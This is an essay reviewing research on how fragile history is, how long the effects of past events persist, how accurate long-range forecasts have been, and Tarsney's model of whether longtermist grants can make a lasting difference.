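Gregory Lewis (2018), in *How fragile was history?*, argues that history is fragile at ordinary moments as well as unusual ones like assassination attempts because, as Lenman argued, trivial delays change who gets born. A child comes from one egg, which differs from month to month, and one of about 100 million genetically distinct sperm.

The change then spreads beyond the family. The new child will behave a little differently from the one who would otherwise have lived, which slightly alters when other people conceive children. Lewis thinks it is not too wild to suggest that nobody alive today would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning.

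Lewis finds it nearly impossible to imagine the twentieth century with everyone who lived through it replaced by a sibling. About half of the siblings would be of a different sex from the person they replaced, which alone could matter a great deal. Henry VIII broke with the Pope after failing to annul a marriage that had produced a daughter but no surviving son. If that daughter had been a boy, he would have had much less reason to seek an annulment.

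One commenter on Lewis's essay suggested that a substitute might be much like the original if the traits that matter most are highly heritable. Lewis answered that siblings often turn out very differently, and that intelligence and personality are only moderately heritable. Another commenter thought siblings exaggerate the difference, because they also grow up at different times and have different places in the family. However much individuals would have differed, history would have changed less if someone else would have done roughly what the originals did.

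### What would probably stay the same

Lewis thinks some broad predictions would hold even in a world full of substitutes, perhaps including predictions about population growth and some technological developments. A one- or two-sentence summary of human history would mention hunting and gathering, farming and industry, but no individuals.

He suggests that some parts of history depend on individuals much more than others. Without Einstein, someone else would eventually have discovered relativity, in line with the technological completion conjecture, but nobody would have written *The Brothers Karamazov* without Dostoevsky. Ideas may fall in between. Other thinkers might have proposed liberalism or communism, but the major religions would probably be very different without Jesus, Muhammad, Confucius or the Buddha.

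These are plausible judgements rather than findings, and the evidence for them varies. People began farming independently in several regions, including the Middle East, China and Mexico, within a few thousand years of one another. That is good evidence of convergence, although a warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age may have helped all of them. The Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and its methods spread before any other society could industrialise on its own. Nobody can tell from a single case whether industrialisation was nearly certain or a fluke.

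A short summary also leaves out much of what a funder cares about. For example, the same two sentences would also describe a world where slave-owning empires had industrialised and kept their slaves.

### A middle degree of fragility

Lewis concludes that people can deliberately shape the long-run future only if history is neither too rigid nor too fragile. If rigid laws govern history, as in the Marxist view that the proletariat's victory is inevitable, trying to change its course is futile. If history is extremely fragile, people change the future all the time but can't foresee how, so they can't steer it. He thinks the truth probably lies in between and may vary by subject. For example, politics might be too chaotic to steer while technology is not, or the other way round.

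A simple formula helps to test this. Suppose an action eventually changes the world by an amount s, for better or worse, and p is the chance that the change is for the better. Then

expected effect = s × (2p − 1)

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Kind of history | Size of the eventual change (s) | Chance that it is for the better (p) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
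| Middling | 10 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Chaotic, with no known tendency | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chaotic, with a slight known tendency | 1,000 | 0.501 | 2 |

The first three rows fit Lewis's conclusion, but the last doesn't. In a chaotic history, a tiny known tendency can be worth as much as a fairly reliable effect in a calmer one.

A commenter used blackjack to illustrate how unpredictable events can add up to a predictable result. The house wins about 50.5% of hands against a competent player, so a record of wins and losses looks random, and 20 hands can go in more than a million different ways. But after 10,000 equal bets the casino has about an 84% chance of being ahead, and after 100,000 the chance is above 99.9%. The commenter acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because forecasters of the long-run future have no similar record of success.

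Another commenter pointed out that the climate is chaotic, yet adding large amounts of greenhouse gas still looks like a bad idea. Lewis agreed that a strong enough push has a predictable effect. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) swings chaotically, but anyone can grab it and hold it still. He thought the effects of gentler pushes might be very hard to work out. Most grants are gentle pushes compared with global emissions.

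A third reply concerned attractors, which are states that many different starting points lead to. A marble released on a ridge between two bowls will end up at the bottom of one of them, and a light tap decides which. The outcome is very stable afterwards, so someone who knows where the ridge is can have a large, lasting and predictable effect. It is hard to know when civilisation is on a ridge and which side is better.

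The outcome of a process can be completely open even when the average effect of changing it is predictable. Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls gradually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Adding one red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. Adding it once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour raises the expected share only to 50.5%.

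Keyboard layouts may have spread in a similar way. The more typists learned QWERTY, the more reason newcomers had to learn it too, so an early push for a rival layout would have achieved far more than a late one.

Lewis's conclusion therefore applies best to modest actions taken at ordinary times. Someone who acts early in a self-reinforcing process, or at a point between two stable outcomes, can predictably influence a very wide future.

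### Who makes the decisions

In *Contingency and history*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2016) compares contrasting cases to try to explain why some historical trajectories are robust and others fragile. He gives no overall verdict on human history. He finds that processes involving whole populations within fairly stable institutions are an important source of robustness, while the rise of command-and-control institutions, in which a few people direct many others (as in armies and centralised states), is an important source of fragility.

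Falling birth rates are an example of a robust process. Birth rates have fallen in nearly every country that has grown rich because millions of couples separately decided to have fewer children, and no single couple could have prevented the decline. In the summer of 1914, by contrast, a few monarchs, ministers and generals decided whether Europe would go to war. Their personalities mattered because each of them could commit millions of other people to fighting.

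*Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner, 2019) describes four cases from human history that Sterelny uses as examples of robust processes, in which a complicated process with many stages led to a predictable outcome. One comes from the historian Peter Turchin's theory of secular cycles, which predicts that all empires go through periods of chronic instability. Such outcomes don't depend on any particular person's decisions, because institutions and culture push the decisions of whole populations in similar directions.

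Turchin's prediction is robust partly because it is vague. It would fit whether an empire collapsed or recovered after a period of instability, a difference that would matter greatly to the people who lived through it. Whether an outcome looks robust depends on how detailed the description is, as Bouterse noted about historical possibility in general.

Ereshefsky and Turner use these cases against the philosopher John Beatty, who argues that historical narratives are especially suited to events that might not have happened. They reply that a historian can also tell a detailed story about an outcome that was highly probable. So a vivid account of turning points, like those in many books on the First World War, is weak evidence that an event was an accident.

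Another philosopher, Eric Desjardins, offers a better test, in which history matters to an outcome if changing earlier events would change the outcome's probability. Suppose an outcome requires two developments in a row, each with a 50% chance, so its probability is 25%. If some earlier event had cut the chance of the first development to 20%, the outcome's probability would have been 10%. The outcome was therefore partly contingent on whether that event happened, even though the outcome was unlikely either way. But history happens only once, so nobody can count how often an outcome would have occurred.

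Sterelny's distinction involves a trade-off for funders. Persuading a president can change a country's policy quickly, but the next president may reverse it. Changing what millions of people want is much harder, but the result should depend less on any one person.

### Replaying evolution

Biologists, unlike historians, can run a process again. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from the distant past. He thought each replay would produce a different living world, because evolution depends on many chance events. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, argued that natural selection repeatedly produces the same solutions, so that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited."

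Zachary Blount reviews the evidence in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), and some of it favours Conway Morris. On the large Caribbean islands, small lizards called anoles have evolved into distinct types for different habitats. Those that run on the ground have long legs, for example, and those that live on twigs have short ones. Jonathan Losos and colleagues showed in 1998 that a twig lizard is usually more closely related to other types on its own island than to twig lizards elsewhere, so the same set of types had evolved separately on each island.

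The main experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski put 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* into flasks of broth containing a little glucose. Every day, his team moves 1% of each population into fresh broth. About every 500 generations, it freezes samples that it can later revive and compare with their descendants. By 2017 the experiment had run for more than 66,500 generations.

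In most respects the 12 populations evolved in parallel. All of them reached similar levels of fitness, with larger cells that grew faster on glucose. But half of them developed faults in DNA repair and so accumulated mutations much faster.

In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one population's flask turned unusually cloudy because the number of bacteria had shot up. They had begun to feed on citrate, which none of the other populations had done. Citrate had been in the broth of every flask from the start, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present.

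Blount wanted to know whether this population had been lucky or whether its earlier history had prepared it. He revived bacteria that the team had frozen at different times and let them evolve again. Over almost three years he tested more than 40 trillion cells. The ability to feed on citrate re-evolved 17 times, always in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later.

By that point, some earlier mutations that had spread for other reasons had made the change more likely. One group of bacteria had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of the glucose eaters, and this happened to equip their metabolism for citrate as well. Around generation 31,000, a rare mutation let citrate into the cell. Natural selection then quickly improved the new ability, so what followed was no longer a matter of luck.

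Joseph Thornton's team found a similar pattern in nature. They reconstructed a hormone receptor from about 440 million years ago and gave it five mutations that had helped make its descendants respond only to cortisol. The altered receptor didn't respond to any hormone. It worked only when they added two more mutations, which had no effect on its sensitivity by themselves.

These results support a position between Gould's and Conway Morris's. Broad features often recur, while a particular innovation can depend on an unlikely sequence of earlier events. The experiment also shows that whether an outcome is contingent may change over time. The bacteria were extremely unlikely to evolve the ability to feed on citrate at the start and much more likely to after 20,000 generations, although nobody looking at them then would have noticed anything special.

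Societies may have a different mixture of chance and necessity from the flasks. The flasks are isolated and their conditions never change, whereas societies trade, fight and copy one another. People can also prepare for innovations deliberately. Natural selection can't favour a mutation because it will be useful 10,000 generations later, but a government can pay for research that has no immediate use.

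Small samples are also a reason for caution. If one population out of 12 makes a discovery, the underlying chance could reasonably be anything from below 1% to nearly 40%. Historians have an even smaller sample, because they can study only one run of human history.

### Old events and present differences

Economists have looked for the lasting effects of past events by testing whether places that differed centuries ago still differ today. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared former European colonies. They argued that Europeans settled and created institutions that protected property where disease killed few settlers, but created institutions for extracting wealth where it killed many. In their account, these institutions largely survived independence. They estimated that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually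 raise its income as much as sevenfold.

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities forced communities in parts of Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared Peruvian districts on either side of the old boundary of this system. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed around 25% less than those outside, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher.

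Such studies suggest that an event's effects can long outlast the government that caused them. The economist Morgan Kelly examined 25 studies from leading journals in *Understanding Persistence* (2020) and doubts many of the findings. According to the paper's slides, 14 of the 25 report a t statistic above 3.3, and six report one above 5.1. A t statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance would typically throw the estimate off. If there were no real effect, a value of at least 3.3 would turn up about once in a thousand studies, and one of at least 5.1 less than once in a million.

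Kelly suspects that these results are weaker than they look. Nearby towns tend to share soil, climate, religion and much of their history, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a study covers 100 towns in ten equal clusters, and all the towns within a cluster are identical. The study effectively has only ten observations, so the true standard error is about 3.2 times as large as the usual formula gives. A t statistic of 5 then falls to about 1.6, which most economists would not count as evidence of an effect.

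Broad geographical trends cause similar trouble. If mistrust and some medieval custom both become more common from north to south, they will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Kelly had already tested how serious this problem is in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, by generating pairs of unrelated variables from random noise in which nearby places had similar values. The usual methods greatly exaggerated the significance of the link between the variables in each pair.

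When Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends to the 25 studies, the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Conley and Kelly (2024) have since proposed two more tests in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. One replaces the historical variable with artificial noise. If the noise predicts the present about as well as the real history does, the original finding deserves little trust. The other test uses artificial outcomes in a similar way.

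Past events could have lasting effects even if Kelly's criticism is right. A result can lose its statistical significance because the data are too weak to detect a real effect, and half of a 25% gap in consumption would still mean a lot of poverty. Dell also compared districts near a boundary, which removes some of the broad differences between distant regions, though neighbouring districts still aren't independent of one another.

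Even perfect statistics would leave a gap in the evidence, because researchers mostly study events they have some reason to think mattered. For each forced labour system with effects that lasted for centuries, there may be hundreds of laws, taxes and wars with effects that vanished within a generation. Persistence studies can show that some effects last, but a funder can't use them to estimate how often effects last. In 2022, Effective Thesis, which suggests research topics to students, still listed as an open project a more systematic study of how persistent changes grow and fade.

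### Scoring a past change

Evidence that an effect lasted also doesn't show what would have happened without the event. The Spanish wanted silver and needed workers to mine it. If they had not set up this forced labour system, they might have set up another in much the same place, with similar results today.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to keep these questions apart. They consider some feature of the world, such as a law or a custom, and an event that affected it. Let T be how long the feature lasts given the event, ΔT the amount of that time that is due to the event, and ΔV the value that the event adds. Then

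significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

value added = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is how much good or harm the feature does per unit of the extra time. Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event made no difference to how long the feature lasted.

In their example, a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It exists in all four periods with the event, but would exist only in the second and third without it. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is one half because the event accounts for two of the four periods. Those two, the first and last, are worth 1 and 8 units, so significance is 4.5 per period. Multiplying the three factors gives 9, the total value of the two added periods.

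The next table applies the formula to three kinds of past change, again with invented numbers.

| Past change | Significance (units a year) | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invention that someone else would have made two years later | 100 | 200 | 0.01 | 200 |
| A novel that nobody else would have written | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| A constitutional clause that would otherwise have come a century later | 10 | 200 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

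The invention is a hundred times as useful as the novel, but its inventor adds no more value than the novelist, because without the inventor it would have arrived only two years later. The clause does best because it is moderately good on all three counts.

MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic with limits. It fits best when an event mainly makes a feature last longer. If a reform improves a school system without making it last longer, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. They therefore sketch an alternative in which significance is the feature's average value per unit of time and contingency is the share of its total value due to the event.

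Their formula also holds under uncertainty with the expected values of V and T, but multiplying the averages of the three factors can give a very wrong answer. Suppose a reform has an even chance of suiting its society. If it does, it will last 1,000 years, but someone else would have introduced it at the same time. If it doesn't, it will last ten years, and nobody else would have tried it. Its average persistence is 505 years and its average contingency is one half, so their product suggests that the reformer adds about 250 years. She actually adds an expected five years, because if the reform suits its society, it would have happened without her.

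## How far ahead forecasts and plans can be trusted

A funder who wants to improve the distant future has to foresee what her grant will do, and the effect has to last. Foresight and influence both fade with time. Researchers have measured how quickly foresight fades over a few decades, but they have to rely on models for longer periods.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of people how likely certain political changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

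Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years they estimated the chance that each of 21 potential nuclear powers, including Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Brazil, would openly declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

The 1988 group included 4 experts on nuclear proliferation, defined as people who had spent a good part of their career studying it. The 1997 group included 11 experts on proliferation and 9 on borders, defined as people who had written about the topic. On each topic, everyone else was a highly educated generalist.

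The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

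The "average rate" column in the table shows the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew how often change would occur, but not where, and forecast that rate every time. No real forecaster could have known the rate in advance.

| Topic and range | How often change occurred | Average rate | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
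| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Proliferation experts did slightly better at forecasting 25 years ahead than generalists did at 10. On average, the experts gave a 72% chance to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% to the rest, while the generalists gave 52% and 13% in their 10-year forecasts. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast per year as they did for proliferation.

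Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind nuclear proliferation differs from the science behind secession. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, and a few questions may be enough to make a good forecast, such as whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions stop it. In 1997, one forecaster reasoned that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nobody has a comparably reliable list of questions for predicting secession.

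Those three countries supply every positive outcome in the nuclear data. Pakistan's tests account for five of the ten, because forecasters considered Pakistan in both years and over several periods. The statistical tests treat all 126 combinations of candidate, year and period as separate evidence, which is the kind of mistake Kelly found in studies of persistence. The experts' advantage may well be real, but the data support it less firmly than the test results suggest.

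### A favourable test

Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear status, which change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They wanted between 5% and 25% of cases to change over 25 years, so that forecasting would be neither hopeless nor trivial. They left out countries such as Iceland because nobody expects them to build nuclear weapons.

When something changes slowly, its present state is a good guide to its future. Someone who answered "no change" to every border question in 1997 would have been right 77% of the time after 25 years. The causes of slow change also tend to last. A hostile neighbour or a weapons programme can still matter decades later, whereas most of what will decide who is US president in 25 years doesn't exist yet. Good results on slow-changing subjects are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast fast-changing ones.

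Sceptics could add that most of the nuclear questions were easy. Tetlock and colleagues reply that experts still did better on the three countries that went nuclear. That comparison is weak, because anyone who gives high probabilities will score well on it. Experts also did better in a stronger comparison that adds Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which worried many people but never declared a bomb.

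The experts may also have benefited from a calm period. In 1997 they put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the other forecasters. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. But the absence of a war doesn't show whether the world was safe or lucky. The two groups' estimates for the next hundred years were closer, at 40% for the experts and 42% for the others.

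Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend in their scores and projected that proliferation experts would still do better than answering 50% every time at a range of 100 years, while border forecasters would lose that advantage just after 50 years. But this is a low standard for rare events. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, where lower is better, and answering "no change" to every question would have scored 0.12 on weapons and 0.23 on borders at 25 years.

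The study supports averaging several people's forecasts, which helped most at the longest range, where random errors were largest. Many forecasters also raised their probability estimates too little for longer periods. An event with a constant 20% chance of happening in any five-year period has a 67% chance of happening within 25 years.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities for events that anyone could later check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) found that most earlier forecasters hadn't. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more.

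Muehlhauser first looked for studies that had scored large collections of such forecasts. He found a few, all with serious flaws. He then collected old forecasts to score himself, but decided the results wouldn't justify the effort. Finally, he commissioned the researchers behind one of the more transparent earlier studies to do a new study of at least 400 forecasts, but he couldn't learn much from that either.

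Vague wording was one obstacle to checking past forecasts. In 1964, a forecaster expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

Forecasts without probabilities are hard to judge even when their wording is clear. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if she gave each a 50% chance and badly if she gave each 90%. Words such as "likely" don't solve this, because people understand them differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

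Selection also distorts the record. People who believe in long-range forecasting quote old predictions that now look brilliant, and people who doubt it quote embarrassing ones, so neither collection shows how often forecasters were right. Forecasters can choose easy questions too, so a high success rate means little unless we know how well a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions.

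The published success rates have these problems. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), a team led by Fye found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer-range forecasts. Each forecast named the year in which something would happen, so a forecast that was right about the technology could still fail because its date was wrong.

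The study that Muehlhauser commissioned followed the same approach, with some odd results. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%. Most people would call the prediction a good one for twelve years ahead, but the study marked it wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

Muehlhauser concluded that this record doesn't settle whether long-range forecasting works. He also questioned a common claim about Tetlock's earlier research, which mostly covered periods of up to five years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), for example, cites Tetlock and Dan Gardner's suggested limit of about five years for geopolitical forecasts. But in the data Muehlhauser checked, experts' accuracy was low even at short range and fell slowly. Their forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two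 years ahead and about 13% at longer ranges, usually three to five years.

A foundation's forecasts may be worse than those in Tetlock's studies. Muehlhauser notes that Open Philanthropy's staff write theirs quickly, often in vague terms, about events with no clear historical rate. What matters most about a grant is often too hard to state precisely. But many of the staff have trained in giving realistic probabilities, which few of Tetlock's early forecasters had done. The foundation planned to keep recording its forecasts to eventually find out how good they are.

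### Which subjects allow longer forecasts

Some subjects are much more predictable than others. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts for the end of the century. When Richard Albright scored its technology forecasts in 2002, he judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, described the computing industry's progress well for nearly half a century. The trend was unusually steady, and it may have lasted partly because chip companies used it to plan their research. A funder can't count on finding such a trend in politics or morality.

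More recent attempts to score famous futurists have produced conflicting verdicts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to examine the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose people who had thought seriously about technology but weren't famous merely for having been right, which reduces selection bias. Arb found and scored hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, judged the results neither great nor terrible.

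Luu's *Futurist predictions* is much harsher. He rates only 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions as accurate, and blames Kaku's habit of treating computers, biotechnology and quantum physics as solutions to every problem. John Naisbitt, who studied newspapers for signs of coming trends, probably had a better general picture than most of the others, but Luu found his predictions too vague to score. Most of Gerard O'Neill's predictions are for dates that haven't arrived. Luu takes the poor record as evidence against current attempts to plan for the long run.

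The two verdicts are easier to reconcile than they seem because they are based partly on different people. A percentage also leaves out predictions too vague or too distant to check, and a careless forecaster may make many of those. A funder can't learn from either exercise how accurate a careful person would be on her particular question.

Futurists may predict some kinds of things better than others. *Futurism's Track Record* gives one reader's impressions, rather than measurements, after tracking down many old predictions. He thinks educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically possible, while futurists judge this much better but often expect it too soon. In his view, nobody has shown much ability to predict the long-term social consequences of new technology. If he is right, people who fund work on a technology's social effects are relying on the kind of forecast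 with the worst record.

### Experts who were too slow

Forecasters can also underestimate how soon something will happen. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran a tournament that included questions about AI. Some participants were AI experts, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave an 8.6% chance. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

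Three other questions asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading by mid-2025. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress.

A forecaster can be uncertain and still be wrong in a particular direction. Suppose her 80% interval for a milestone runs from 2027 to 2050, leaving only a 10% chance that it arrives before 2027. If several milestones arrive in the first tenth of her distributions, she should move her intervals earlier rather than widen them at both ends.

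The four questions about AI aren't independent tests, since one period of unexpectedly fast progress could have caused all the errors. Some AI forecasts also err in the other direction, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than its authors later measured. A funder can't assume that experts always underestimate progress, but she can check whether their recent forecasts on her subject were too fast or too slow.

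### How later events erase an effect

Even if a funder forecasts correctly and her grant succeeds, something may later undo the result. Tarsney (2022) models this possibility in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He considers actions meant to put the world into a better state that lasts, such as one with a fairer constitution or one in which civilisation has survived.

As in the framework of MacAskill and colleagues, the benefit ends when the better state would have come about anyway. Tarsney therefore counts any event, good or bad, after which the state of the world no longer depends on what the funder did. If she helped prevent human extinction, a later catastrophe that killed everyone would end the effect. So would the appearance of another intelligent species that would have replaced humanity after an extinction.

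Let r be the average number of these events per year. If they come at a steady rate, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). For a civilisation that stays on Earth, Tarsney's formula is

expected value = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here p is the amount by which the action raises the probability of the better state, v is how much better that state is per year, and T is the time after which nothing can make a difference. In Tarsney's example, T is 500 million years, roughly when the Sun might make the Earth uninhabitable. When T is very long compared with 1/r, the integral is almost exactly 1/r, and the formula becomes

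expected value = p × v / r

Suppose a grant raises the chance of a reform by one percentage point, and the reform is worth 1,000 units a year. Then p × v is 10 units a year. If r is 1% a year, the reform's effect lasts 100 years on average and the grant is worth 1,000 units. If r is 0.01%, the effect lasts 10,000 years on average and the grant is worth 100,000 units.

| Yearly rate of erasing events (r) | Years of benefit on average | Chance the effect survives 100 years | Chance it survives 1,000 years |
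|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.005% | almost none |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

Being unsure about r makes the expected value larger than a middle estimate of r would suggest. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the expected duration is the average of 100 and 10,000 years, or 5,050 years. Using the average of the two rates instead would give only about 200 years. The possibility of very long persistence therefore accounts for most of the expected value, even for someone who considers it unlikely.

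### Convergence and upheaval

Strong convergence and constant upheaval each increase r. Suppose a campaign persuades a country to ban a cruel practice. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the country would have passed the ban anyway, and a 0.5% chance that a war or revolution overturns it. Either event ends the campaign's effect, so the two rates add up to 1% and the effect lasts 100 years on average. Even with no risk of war or revolution, the average would rise only to 200 years.

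Anyone who thinks that history is on a fixed course, or that civilisation moves from one crisis to the next, should doubt that their reforms will make a lasting difference. Influence lasts longest in something like Lewis's middle zone, when a society could settle into either of two states and would then stay there.

Tarsney thinks the worry that people don't know how to change the far future is much more serious than the worry that they lack the power to. Someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, and include enough scientific discoveries and correct predictions to convince them to follow it.

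The rate may also change over time. Suppose r is 1% a year for a century, after which lock-in reduces it to zero for a million years. The effect has a 37% chance of lasting until lock-in, so its average duration is about 370,000 years, compared with 100 years if r stayed at 1%. But if the world would converge on the same locked-in state whatever anyone did beforehand, the earlier change would make no lasting difference.

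Tarsney keeps r constant, partly for simplicity and partly because he wants his assumptions to be unfavourable to longtermism. Many longtermists think civilisation is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be safer afterwards. Tarsney considers this plausible but speculative, since people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that now worry us.

### An hour of healthy life a year

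To see whether later events erase too much of an action's effect, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme, such as giving children vitamin A, which he estimates would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work to reduce the risk of extinction over the next thousand years.

He deliberately uses a low estimate of what the second grant achieves. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, the chance of surviving would rise by at least one percentage point. One million dollars pays for 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours people would work in that time, so its share of the improvement is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one chance in 50 trillion.

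A civilisation about as large and happy as today's would produce 6 billion years of healthy life every year. Multiplying this by p gives 0.00012 years, or about an hour. So for each year the effect lasts after the first thousand, the grant yields an expected hour of healthy life. With r at 1%, the expected total is 100 hours. To match the health programme, the effect would have to last more than 80 million years on average.

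The result changes if people settle other stars. The farther they spread, the more stars they reach, roughly in proportion to the cube of the distance. Tarsney therefore adds a growing term:

expected value = p × ∫ [v + w × N(t)] × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

N(t) is the number of stars people have settled by year t, and w is the value each star adds per year. Tarsney assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. T is now 10¹⁴ years, about when the last stars burn out. The table shows the value of the extinction grant as a multiple of the health programme's value.

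| Yearly rate of erasing events (r) | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |

With space settlement, the extinction grant does more good if erasing events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, they must happen less often than about once every 83 million years, which is a demanding condition for a civilisation on a single planet. But these thresholds depend heavily on the low value of p. If $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and the future solar system holds a hundred times as much value as the present world, the extinction grant does more good in the Earth-only case whenever the rate of erasing events is below 0.6% a year.

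Nobody knows r well enough to choose a row. Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 1% a year, but he sees no clear reason to exclude rates so small that they would hardly matter even over the lifetime of the stars. No collection of forecasts tests foresight over more than a century, so Tetlock's 25 years of evidence hardly narrow the range.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Tarsney accounts for this uncertainty by including optimistic possibilities with very small probabilities. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 0.0001% or less. The extinction grant is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme, even if the outlook is pessimistic in every other case. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star could support an astronomical number of digital minds raises the figure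 into the billions.

Longtermism therefore survives the objection that later events erase what we do, if one simply maximises expected value. But the argument may rest on extremely unlikely outcomes. In the first case, the chance that the grant saves civilisation and both optimistic assumptions hold is 2 × 10⁻²⁰, or about one in 50 billion billion. A person who ignored every outcome less likely than one in a trillion would choose the health programme.

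Many people think it unreasonable to let such small probabilities decide anything, though philosophers have struggled to say where the reasoning goes wrong. More hopeful assumptions make the problem less severe. One estimate that Tarsney mentions implies that $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten million. If space settlement and a low r are also more likely than not, the case no longer depends on such extreme odds. Two funders who treat small probabilities the same way could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about p and r.

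Tarsney thinks the difficulty of making a lasting difference is serious and should probably affect how people spend money, but is not fatal to longtermism. He also suspects that longtermists should often think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. With r at 0.001%, for example, nearly all of the extinction grant's expected value comes within the first million years or so, even if people settle other star systems.

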